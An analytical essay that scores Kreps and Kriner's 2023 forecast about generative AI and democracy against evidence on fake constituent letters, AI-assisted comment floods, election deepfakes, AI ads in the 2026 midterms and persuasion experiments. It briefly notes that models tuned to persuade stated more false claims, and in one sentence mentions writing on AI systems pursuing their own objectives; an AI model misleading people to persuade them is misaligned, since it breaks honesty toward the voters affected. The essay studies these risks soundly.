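# Kreps and Kriner's 2023 forecast of how generative AI threatens democracy

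## What the essay predicted and how to make it checkable

*How AI Threatens Democracy*, an essay by Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, appeared in the Journal of Democracy in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kreps and Kriner argued that generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video on request, endangers representation, accountability and public trust. Representation here means that officials learn what their constituents want and respond to it, and accountability means that voters learn what officials have done and reward or punish them at elections. The Journal of Democracy later included the essay in a collection, *AI's Democracy Dilemma*.

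The Journal ran the essay in a set of six on AI. In their introduction, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2023), the editors asked whether AI would end humanity, put people out of work, or help them flourish. Other contributors wrote about AI systems that pursue their own objectives, the advantage autocracies have in gathering data, job losses, and how to rebuild democratic institutions. Kreps and Kriner dismissed an existential threat from AI as not plausibly imminent. In the same set, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that superhuman AI could arrive within a few years to a couple of decades and that the world had to prepare for catastrophe, including human extinction.

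### From cheap text to distrust

Kreps and Kriner's argument starts from a chatbot's ability to write any number of fluent, distinct messages at almost no cost, with little to help readers tell them apart from human writing. They trace the effects of these messages first on officials, then on voters, and then on what people in general are willing to believe.

Officials can learn what constituents want from polls, which Kreps and Kriner thought were mostly safe from AI-generated content for the time being. But most citizens know little about any particular policy, so legislators have good reason to pay the most attention to people who care enough to write in. This gives others a reason to engage in astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support, for example with letters from constituents who do not exist. Astroturfing is decades older than AI, but generative AI lets one person write thousands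 of different letters on either side of any issue. In a 2020 experiment, Kreps and Kriner found that state legislators answered AI-written letters about as often as human ones. An official who takes such mail at face value could misjudge which issues constituents care about and where they stand.

The same trick works on government agencies. Congress writes laws in broad terms and leaves agencies to settle the details, including value judgements such as how much economic growth to give up for public health. Through the public comment process, a US agency must accept and consider the public's views on a proposed rule. Kreps and Kriner concede that comments have always come disproportionately from the interests with most at stake, but they still think the process gives agency rules some democratic legitimacy. A flood of fake comments in 2017 was detected because most of them were duplicates,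 but a language model can word every comment differently.

Voters need to know what officials did in order to hold them to account. Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election was an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion in a target population. Kreps and Kriner note that its posts contained small errors of English that may have limited its impact. ChatGPT removes these errors, and Kreps and Kriner think disinformation could become "far more effective" than it was in 2016 if ChatGPT is combined with microtargeting, which means using data about a small group or a single person to fit a political message to them. At the extreme, voters would judge officials on a substantially false record, and elections would "cease to provide a genuine mechanism of accountability". A footnote connects this to desensitization, an idea from political theory that describes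 voters' beliefs about an incumbent responding less and less to the incumbent's performance.

The last step can happen even if nobody is fooled. If people know that much of what they see may be fake, a sensible defence is to believe nothing, but then they also reject genuine reporting. Kreps and Kriner expect falling trust in the media to reduce trust in government. They think some people will stop paying attention and the rest will rely more on party loyalty as a shortcut, which deepens polarization. In *Artificial Intelligence and elections*, Kreps (2025) later added another harm, the liar's dividend, which is the advantage gained by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. Officials can lose trust too, since a legislator who suspects that the mail is fake has less reason to act on the real letters.

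### Why the forecast is hard to score

Kreps and Kriner call the potential consequences for democracy "immediate and severe", but after that they mostly write "could" and "may". Their firmest predictions are that new tools for making fake content "will erode" trust in the media and that voters who stay engaged "will likely" rely more on cues such as partisanship. They give no probabilities, sizes or dates for any of these predictions, and they never mention the 2024 elections, which were a year away.

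In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs forecasting tournaments, complains that pundits who make predictions of this kind describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy (Tetlock, 2015). Gardner (2015) writes in *Superforecasting*, a book written with Tetlock, that a forecaster who says something could or might happen may "be saying almost anything".

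Kreps and Kriner set out to describe a threat and suggest protections against it, and such a warning can be sound even if the danger never arrives. Still, they made a claim about timing when they used the word "immediate", and Kreps has treated the essay as open to refutation. In February 2025, she cited it among the warnings that the 2024 elections had shown to be "overblown or at least premature". The essay gave no dates, so it is hard to say whether it overstated the size of the danger or only got the timing wrong, in which case it may still come true.

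The Journal of Democracy's *Will AI End Democracy?* (2023) adds a condition in its summary of the essay: "If we fail to act," mounting mistrust will polarize societies and tear at institutions. The "will" is firmer than most of the essay, but the "if" lets a defender reply, should nothing bad happen, that people acted. Kreps later gave part of the credit for a quiet 2024 to preparation by governments, platforms and the public. She may be right, but this reply needs evidence that the protections were in place and that they made the difference.

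Two of the essay's claims are also in tension. In the part on accountability, Kreps and Kriner say that AI and microtargeting could make disinformation far more effective than Russia's effort in 2016. In the part on trust, they write that "political persuasion is difficult", that people's views tend to be entrenched, and that misinformation need not change minds. If persuasion is that difficult, they need to explain how AI would make disinformation so much more effective.

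Better English gives little reason to expect AI propaganda to work far better than human propaganda has, since the research Kreps and Kriner cite found the two equally believable. Microtargeting is a more plausible advantage, because it might find the few voters who can still be persuaded, and a few are enough in a close race. Misinformation might instead distort what people believe about an official's record without changing how they vote. The public would then be worse informed, but accountability was already weak for reasons that have little to do with AI.

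The tension between the essay's claims about accountability and trust lets it fit almost any outcome. A gullible public would support the first claim, and a stubborn, cynical one would support the second. The claims therefore need to be scored separately, and evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

### Five claims that evidence can test

Vague forecasts can still be scored. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a procedure for documents such as intelligence estimates, where "fair chance" might mean 20% to one reader and 80% to another. They extract each forecast event from the text and set a time period if the text lacks one. Several readers then estimate the probability the text implies, setting aside their own views. Other people, who never see the document, research whether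 the event happened. Across 14 documents and 237 events, most readers could assign a probability to nearly every event. When two researchers both gave a definite answer about whether an event happened, they agreed 79% of the time.

Extracting events and fixing a period both work for Kreps and Kriner's essay. The period from October 2023 through the US midterms of November 2026 also includes a presidential election, and three years is a generous reading of "immediate". Inferring probabilities works poorly because "could" is compatible with almost any probability. Lehner and colleagues also exclude forecasts that depend on another event, which rules out "if we fail to act", so whether safeguards help has to be a separate claim.

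| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written letters from invented constituents mislead officials about what their districts want | A real campaign (not an experiment) after which officials changed a vote, a position or a priority because of letters that turned out to be fake | Offices spot or discount such mail, or check it against polls, calls and meetings before acting |
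| AI-written comments flood the public comment process and agencies cannot tell | An audit finds many distinct AI-written comments, under false or borrowed names, that an agency had taken for genuine public opinion | Agencies or outsiders catch the floods in time, or audits of large comment files find few fakes |
| AI-made falsehoods mislead voters until elections stop holding officials to account | Many voters hold false beliefs that trace back to AI-made content, and votes follow those beliefs instead of what officials did | Few voters see the content, or it barely moves their beliefs or votes |
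| AI-made content leads people to distrust information in general and fall back on party loyalty | Trust in news and government drops further than earlier trends would suggest, with evidence tying the drop to AI; politicians profit from the liar's dividend | Trust holds steady, or falls at its old pace or for other reasons |
| Detection software, restraint by AI companies and digital literacy reduce these harms | Tests outside the laboratory show fewer successful deceptions, with no loss of trust in genuine material | Detectors make too many mistakes, people evade company rules, or training makes the public doubt everything |

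Some of these predictions are easier to test than others. A fully successful flood of fake comments would go undetected, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence by itself. A better test would be to contact a sample of the named commenters and ask whether they wrote the comments. Americans' trust in government had already been falling for half a century, as Kreps and Kriner acknowledge, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The claim about voters needs the strongest evidence. An AI-made lie that loses one candidate a few hundred votes does harm, but it is far from showing that elections have stopped working.

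### Capability, use and effect

Each claim about a threat combines three questions: capability (can AI do what the claim describes?), use (is anyone doing it?) and effect (does it cause the predicted harm?).

Before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, robocalls in Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. The voice was a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video showing something that did not happen. The calls show that software could imitate Biden (capability) and that somebody used it to discourage voting (use). Their effect on turnout is unknown. Biden won the primary handily, as Kreps points out, so the calls did not change the winner, but the result does not show how many people, if any, stayed at home because of them. To find out, a researcher would have to compare turnout among people who got the call with turnout among similar people who did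 not.

Evidence on AI persuasion in general is also thinner for the real world than for experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI-generated content shifts people's beliefs in experiments at least as well as non-expert humans can. Outside the laboratory, researchers have documented real attempts to influence people with AI, but not widespread ones. Systematic evidence that AI manipulation is common in the real world, or effective compared with human-made content, is limited. One possible reason is that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. This bears directly on the argument from cheap text, because generative AI lowers the cost of production, the smaller of the two.

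Showing that generative AI can do something doesn't establish that it has caused harm, though the two are easy to confuse. If a legislator's office answers an AI-written letter, that is evidence that the office thought the letter worth a reply, but not that the legislator changed a vote. Simon and Altay (2025) make a similar distinction about elections in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, where they grant that generative AI has "incredible capabilities" but conclude that people have overestimated its influence on results.

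It is also a mistake to treat an uneventful election as proof of safety. In *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) of New York University report that they found only 71 examples when they tried to build a database of AI use in political communications. They attribute the small number to poor data. Meta and Google label some AI-made political ads for viewers but omit the label from the ads' metadata, so the team had to check the ads by hand for a small grey line of text. They thought calling 2024 the "AI election that wasn't" was no better supported than the earlier alarm. A low count from such a limited search cannot rule out wider use, although a deception big enough to swing a national election would probably have left more evidence. Kreps herself warns that past success "does not guarantee future immunity".

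Some of these harms can also occur outside elections. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, published in the same journal as Kreps and Kriner's essay, Jackson and Woolley (2025) urged a shift in attention from the 2024 elections to slower dangers, among them the erosion of representative democracy as AI-backed efforts replace political communication. A forged letter to a state senator, or ten thousand fake comments on a pollution rule, can do damage in a year without an election.

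## Fake constituent letters and public comments

Kreps and Kriner's main evidence that AI can mislead officials about their constituents is the experiment they ran on state legislators in 2020. Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Kreps and Kriner gave these twelve letters as examples to imitate to GPT-3, which was OpenAI's best language model at the time. Blackwood (2023), in Cornell's summary *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, reports that GPT-3 wrote 100 letters for each side of each issue, or 1,200 in all.

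The researchers invented senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). They called about 30 offices to ask how much email arrived each week, so that they could space out their messages and avoid spam filters. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, four or five each, alternating between letters written by students and by AI. Kreps and Kriner measured credibility by replies, reasoning in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that a busy legislator would not answer a clearly robotic message.

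### What a reply can show

Legislators answered 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. The difference is statistically significant, and it made the AI letters about 11% less likely to get a reply. An astroturfer could make up for this by sending 12% more letters, at almost no cost.

Kreps and Kriner have given two conflicting accounts of the results by issue. In the Journal of Democracy, they wrote that letters written by GPT-3 did as well as human ones on three issues and only 2% worse, on average, on the other three. In their Brookings article, the gap is 2% overall and 4% on the three issues where AI did worse (policing, reproductive rights and taxes). The Brookings version fits the totals. If half the issues show no gap and each issue got a similar number of emails, the other half must average about 3.8 points to produce 1.9 overall. In the Journal of Democracy essay,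 they seem to have applied the overall figure to the three weaker issues. The difference matters a little because 4 points out of about 17 is nearly a quarter of the replies.

A bigger limitation is that the "human" letters didn't come from constituents either. Students wrote them under invented names. The experiment therefore shows that AI-written letters did almost as well as student-written ones when both were fake, but not how either would have done compared with real letters from constituents.

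A reply, which Kreps and Kriner counted as a success, does not prove that the letter fooled anyone. One AI letter, arguing against gun control, came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. The legislator who received it wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was the right name, but still agreed with the letter and asked for a meeting, Gothamist reported.

The experiment also didn't test the effect of thousands of letters, which the essay warns about, because each legislator got only two or three AI letters. A sudden surge of letters from unknown names might look more suspicious than a single letter, or it might impress an office that never answers any of them. In The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former congressman recalled briefing memos that usually included a tally of emails and calls on an upcoming vote. Fake letters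 could distort such a tally even if no one answered them. Kreps and Kriner didn't measure whether the letters changed any legislator's view of the district.

The same article concludes that legislators "were conned by code", which is a stronger claim than the data support. It also prints two sample letters, one by a student and one by GPT-3, with the labels swapped from those in Kreps and Kriner's own article.

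After the experiment, the researchers told the legislators what they had done, and several wrote back to explain what had made them suspicious. Some ignored any email that didn't identify the sender as a local. Some knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. A legislator from a poorer district said that constituents there "write like they talk" and that the AI letters were too formal. Most of these defences depend on the district being small, and a better model with access to a voter list could get around many of them by using real names and mentioning real streets. GPT-3's mistakes are also a poor guide to what 2026 models would write.

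Daniel Linville, a member of West Virginia's House of Delegates, objected to the experiment and complained that the professors would not answer questions about faking constituents, according to Erick Erickson's column *Probably needs to be a law* in The Intermountain. Erickson wrongly wrote that AI had generated all the letters. Many state legislators share a few staff or have none, so time spent on an invented constituent leaves less for real ones, even if the letter changes nobody's mind.

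### The 2017 flood succeeded or failed without AI

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of them, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million supporting net neutrality. About 1.6 million more, also supporting net neutrality, came from unknown sources.

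The industry's contractors mostly needed names, much more than text, and they copied these from marketing lists or, in one case, from stolen data posted online. The essay's claim that more than 90% of the comments for repeal were duplicates probably comes from Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*. In that report, 94% of all 21.7 million electronic comments, for and against repeal, were duplicates or near-duplicates. Duplicates are weak evidence of fraud, since real people who sign a form letter also send them.

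Software in 2017 could already vary the wording of fake comments. On May 24, 86,237 comments arrived in the same second, and no two were exactly alike. But they shared a structure, with "functioned supremely well" in one and "functioned fabulously smoothly" in another. A modern language model would vary the structure too, and a sender could spread out the submissions without any AI.

Kreps and Kriner call this flood "unsuccessful" because people detected it, and in their Brookings article they say the government foiled it. But the FCC repealed the net neutrality rules, as the sponsors of the industry campaign wanted. It also said it would disregard most of the comments because so many were duplicates, according to the Benton Institute's *The FCC asked for net neutrality opinions, then rejected most of them*. Along with the fakes, the FCC threw out genuine form letters that millions of people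 had signed.

The fake comments did not necessarily cause the FCC's 2017 repeal of net neutrality. According to PC Gamer's *Almost everyone who sent the FCC a unique comment last year*, Stanford researcher Ryan Singel counted 800,000 comments that were both real and unique, and 99.7% of them supported net neutrality. The FCC repealed it anyway. Internal documents obtained by the attorney general describe the industry's goal as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". Such cover is useful to an official who has already decided, whether or not the official believes the comments. Kreps and Kriner worry that fake comments will mislead agencies that want to know what the public thinks, but in 2017 the FCC seems not to have cared much what the public thought.

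### Campaigns since 2023

In the best-known recent case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items before it get fewer than ten comments. In a story that GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Los Angeles Times reporters traced the emails to CiviClick, which calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform.

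One of the emails thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Others came from a single address but carried different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and five answered. Two had sent the emails under their names, and three knew nothing about them. Five answers are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake, and the agency drew no conclusion.

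The headline's two claims, that AI generated the comments and that the comments swayed the decision, are both less certain than they look. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also refers to at least 20,000 "AI-generated" comments. But the reporters could not establish how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that it had used any. Clevinger has an interest in denying it, and campaigners for the rules don't believe him, but the evidence for AI use is mostly the company's own advertising. Clevinger also said that the firm had contacted more than half a million people. If 4% of them had agreed to send a message, the campaign could have produced 20,000 real comments.

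Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said in a sponsored article that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he had an incentive to exaggerate. The board was also under pressure from local governments, almost 40 of which opposed the rules by Klink's count, and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge the rules in court. The result would have been reversed if two members had switched sides, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody has shown that two members voted no because of them.

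A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area followed a similar course. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent at least 85 emails opposing a rule to phase out gas water heaters. In spring 2026, the air district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of that year, though the Council would not say what the money was for. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 emails used people's names without their consent, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a press release from the Sierra Club, which supports such rules. The sequence matches the forecast, since staff recommended the delay after the fake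 emails were sent. But one person could type 85 emails in a day or two, so the campaign hardly needed AI to write them.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named had not sent them. CiviClick had also helped produce those emails. Idaho lawmakers got emails in the names of real constituents urging them to repeal the state's grocery tax. Finney of Idaho Reports writes that one lawmaker found an email in his own name. Senator Camille Blaylock, who supported repeal, told colleagues that the emails "give me pause" about backing it that year. Her response is the clearest sign in any of these cases that fake mail influenced a legislator, though it made her less willing to do what the emails asked. Finney's report doesn't mention AI.

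Detecting fake comments doesn't always change the decision. In March 2026, Ohio's Power Siting Board refused a permit for a large solar farm although dozens of the comments against it appeared to use false names or addresses. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the problem but said there was substantial opposition without those comments. The board relied heavily on local governments, which opposed the project. But the developer found that, with duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments excluded, nearly half of those from nearby towns supported it.

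In California, lawmakers have asked the attorney general to investigate, and the Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill under which AI systems would not count as members of the public under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws. Cabaldon argued that AI-generated requests and comments were already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). The bill would help with comments that bots submit openly, but it would do less about the cases above, where the comments arrived under people's names and an agency would first have to find out that those people had not sent them.

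Checking consent would also be fairer than trying to ban AI text. A ban would block constituents who use a chatbot to turn a real complaint into a readable letter, but it would allow fake form letters that a human wrote and a company sent in a stranger's name.

### Polls as a fallback, and AI on the officials' side

Kreps and Kriner advise officials who can't trust their mail to rely more on polls and town meetings. Their essay assumes that polls are mostly safe from AI, but that is no longer true of many online polls. In a 2025 PNAS study, the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an AI agent that takes online surveys while posing as a person with a consistent background. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed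 which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

Those polls were close to tied, so a few added answers were enough. Misleading an official about an issue would usually take more. In a poll of 1,500 people who are evenly split, 52 extra answers raise one side to only about 52%, and raising it to 60% takes 375. At Westwood's price, 375 answers still cost less than $20, but someone would also have to get that many invented people into the survey. Polls that recruit by phone or post are harder to enter. Westwood showed that the attack is possible but did not show that anyone has carried it out on a political poll. Town meetings remain a safer check, but they mostly attract people who already feel strongly.

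AI can also help offices answer their mail. In experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, people read replies to a constituent's letter and rated how much they could trust the legislator. Generic boilerplate scored poorly, and replies that AI drafted with human oversight scored higher, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023). Such replies can help an office that can't keep up, but they don't address the threat to what legislators know about their constituents. An office could send warm, specific replies to thousands of people and learn nothing from their letters. It could also send them to people who don't exist, so a reply would no longer be evidence that a human had found the letter credible.

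*The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, a set of slides by Kreps (2023), proposes a more direct remedy, which is to use language models to filter out inauthentic messages and connect legislators with real constituents. This depends on software that can distinguish, from text alone, a fake letter from one a real person wrote with AI help.

Kreps and Kriner were right that AI can write convincing constituent letters and public comments, and today's models support that claim more strongly than GPT-3 did. Since the 2024 elections, people have sent mail to officials in several states under other people's names, but there is little evidence that AI wrote it. No case yet shows an official changing a decision because of AI-written letters or comments that turned out to be fake. A case in Southern California comes closest, and it makes agencies seem more vulnerable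 than legislators, who often know the people whose names appear on their mail.

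## Persuasion and the elections of 2024 to 2026

An official can check a suspicious letter against a list of constituents, but voters have no similar way to check most of what they see about officials. Kreps and Kriner's claim about accountability would therefore be the more serious one if it were true.

### English was not the main limit in 2016

Kreps and Kriner suggest that mistakes in English may have limited the impact of Russia's social media posts in 2016. There is better evidence that the posts' impact was limited because they mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023, Nature Communications) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and matched their answers to the accounts they followed. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw the most.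 Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

Their study covers one platform and leaves out the Democratic emails that Russian intelligence stole and leaked, so it can't show that Russian interference as a whole had no effect. But better grammar would not have put the posts in front of more undecided voters.

The essay cites two experiments on AI text, which had similar results. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), which the essay cites as a preprint, Goldstein and colleagues took six real propaganda articles from Russian or Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles making the same points. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's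 articles were about as persuasive as the propaganda that foreign campaigns had already produced without it.

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2022), Kreps, McCain and Brundage ran three experiments with news stories written by GPT-2, an older model. Readers mostly couldn't distinguish the stories from human writing, but the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy. Goldstein and colleagues may have gotten a different result because they asked about factual claims that few people had considered, such as whether Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Planting a belief like that is probably easier than changing an opinion. This matters for accountability because many voters also know little about their representative's record.

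### What the counts from 2024 found

Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the world's 2024 elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI would cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

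Older methods were also more common. The News Literacy Project, cited by Kapoor and Narayanan, found that misinformation about the US election used "cheap fakes", such as slowed or cut video, seven times as often as AI. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a real speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

The cost comparison does not fully answer Kreps and Kriner, who worry about volume. One fake video costs only a few hundred dollars, but a thousand different ones would cost hundreds of thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more convincingly that distribution is the limiting factor, since additional falsehoods compete for the same attention. They expect partisans who already agree with these falsehoods to consume most of them.

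The fake Biden call in New Hampshire fits this argument. It played a fixed recording that a voice impersonator could have made, and the FCC used existing robocall rules to fine the man responsible $6 million. The call also could only work if listeners believed that the president was phoning to tell them not to vote.

Sorting cases by whether they were meant to deceive can miss harm to accountability, though. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won Indonesia's presidency after a campaign that used AI-generated cartoons to make him look likable. NPR (2024) reported that a party backing him also used AI to show the late dictator Suharto, Prabowo's former father-in-law, endorsing its candidates. The cartoons could draw attention away from Prabowo's record without anyone believing they were real. Whether they did is unknown, and campaigns softened candidates' images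 long before AI.

Other counts used different rules. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists who study threats to public information, searched news reports, government statements and research, and found 215 incidents in 2024. It judged that AI had played a harmful role in 69% of them. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only content that went viral. It found 16 cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the US election, the institute reported no evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result, but warned that the data were too limited to be sure.

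These totals can't be added or ranked, because the same fake video might appear in all three counts but be classed as a parody in only one. Still, in all three counts, researchers who searched for AI fakes in dozens of countries found hundreds at most.

Simon and Altay argue that this is unsurprising. Voters' choices depend mostly on factors such as party loyalty and the economy, people already have more political content than they can read, and mass persuasion rarely works well whatever tools a campaign uses. Critics reply that the counts depend on what journalists and fact-checkers notice, and they are more likely to notice public images and videos. AI text usually carries no sign of its origin, and private messages are hard for outsiders to see. In Jaipur, for instance, a trader told NPR that friends had forwarded him AI-made memes on a messaging app.

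The critics are right that the counts of AI use are too low, probably by a lot. But for the prediction of failed accountability to hold, hidden messages would also have to change what people believed about officials, and surveys of voters could detect that change even if nobody ever found the messages.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political advertisers spent far more on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms than in the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. In May 2026, its researchers counted 33 ads and about $20 million in spending. By mid-October, they had counted 220 ads and $137 million. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million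 promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited a figure of $187 million from Poynter, a journalism institute.

The tally is a minimum because the team's method would miss some uses of AI, such as a script that a chatbot wrote. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the team followed news reports, searched for disclaimers and looked for AI-made visuals. Journalists may also have looked harder for AI in 2026 than in 2024, so the size of the increase, more than 3,000-fold, is less certain than the increase itself.

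Sponsors paid an estimated $137 million to run 220 AI ads, or about $620,000 each, which also supports the argument about distribution. But AI ads were a small part of what voters saw. In the two weeks to October 11 alone, the two sides spent $463 million on Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

Kreps and Kriner's main example of a deceiver was a foreign government, but American campaigns and political groups sponsored these ads. Republicans paid for 81% of the 220 ads and Democrats for 12%. Many of the ads were jokes or exaggerations. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, describes ads that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator. Few viewers would mistake these for real footage.

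Other ads came closer to what Kreps and Kriner feared. In May, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact reported that one shows a lifelike Talarico appearing to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" in a scene that never took place. Talarico responded with an ad in which he walked past television sets showing the attacks and denied their claims one by one. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham (2026) in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*.

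Talarico won. NPR ran a headline after the midterms saying that AI ads had not swayed voters, but election results can't establish that. The ads might have taken 2% of the vote from Talarico in a race he would otherwise have won by more. They might also have done nothing, or helped him by giving him something to campaign against. His opponent, Ken Paxton, had problems of his own, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms. Advertising spending doesn't settle the question either, since Talarico's side paid for only 27% of the advertising in the race in early October. The Express Tribune (2026) quoted strategists and experts who thought, months before the vote, that such ads appeared to be effective, but their impressions are no better as evidence. Measuring the effect would require showing the ads to randomly chosen voters in an experiment.

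Foreign governments also used AI. In August 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles for websites posing as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative. Most of the operation's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed another Iranian operation, which relied on fake reporters. A company can see what such users ask its own chatbot to write, but not operations that run on other companies' models, and it usually knows little about whether readers believed the result.

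A website with ties to Russia provides a clearer test of what AI adds to propaganda. Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the site before and after it started using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones. The higher output was a real gain for the propagandists, but it was far too small a change to call a revolution in disinformation.

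### What experiments show about persuasion

The essay expected AI's advantage to come from fluent writing and microtargeting. Experiments since then suggest that conversation matters more than either.

Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues published the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in Science in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. These conversations persuaded people substantially more than reading a short AI-written message did. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it to use many facts and pieces of evidence also helped a lot. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimated that combining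 every advantage would shift agreement by about 16 points. But the techniques that made models most persuasive also tended to make them state more false claims.

Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Nature published in the same month. About 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, supporters of the other side moved by around 10 points. The American shifts were smaller, probably because Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before. The 3.9-point shift was still about four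 times what earlier experiments found for ordinary video ads.

Evidence that microtargeting works is mixed but mostly negative. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, and messages tailored to each reader's characteristics were no more persuasive than the best general ones. A 2026 study in PNAS also found no gain from tailoring. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025) did find a gain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed more afterwards were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. Tailoring may have helped in this study because the debates mostly avoided topics on which people held very strong views.

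Campaigns may also know less about voters than their software suggests. Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' attitudes, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Shuham reported that a Democratic fundraising firm tried a similar approach with invented donors but gave up when the donors turned into stereotypes.

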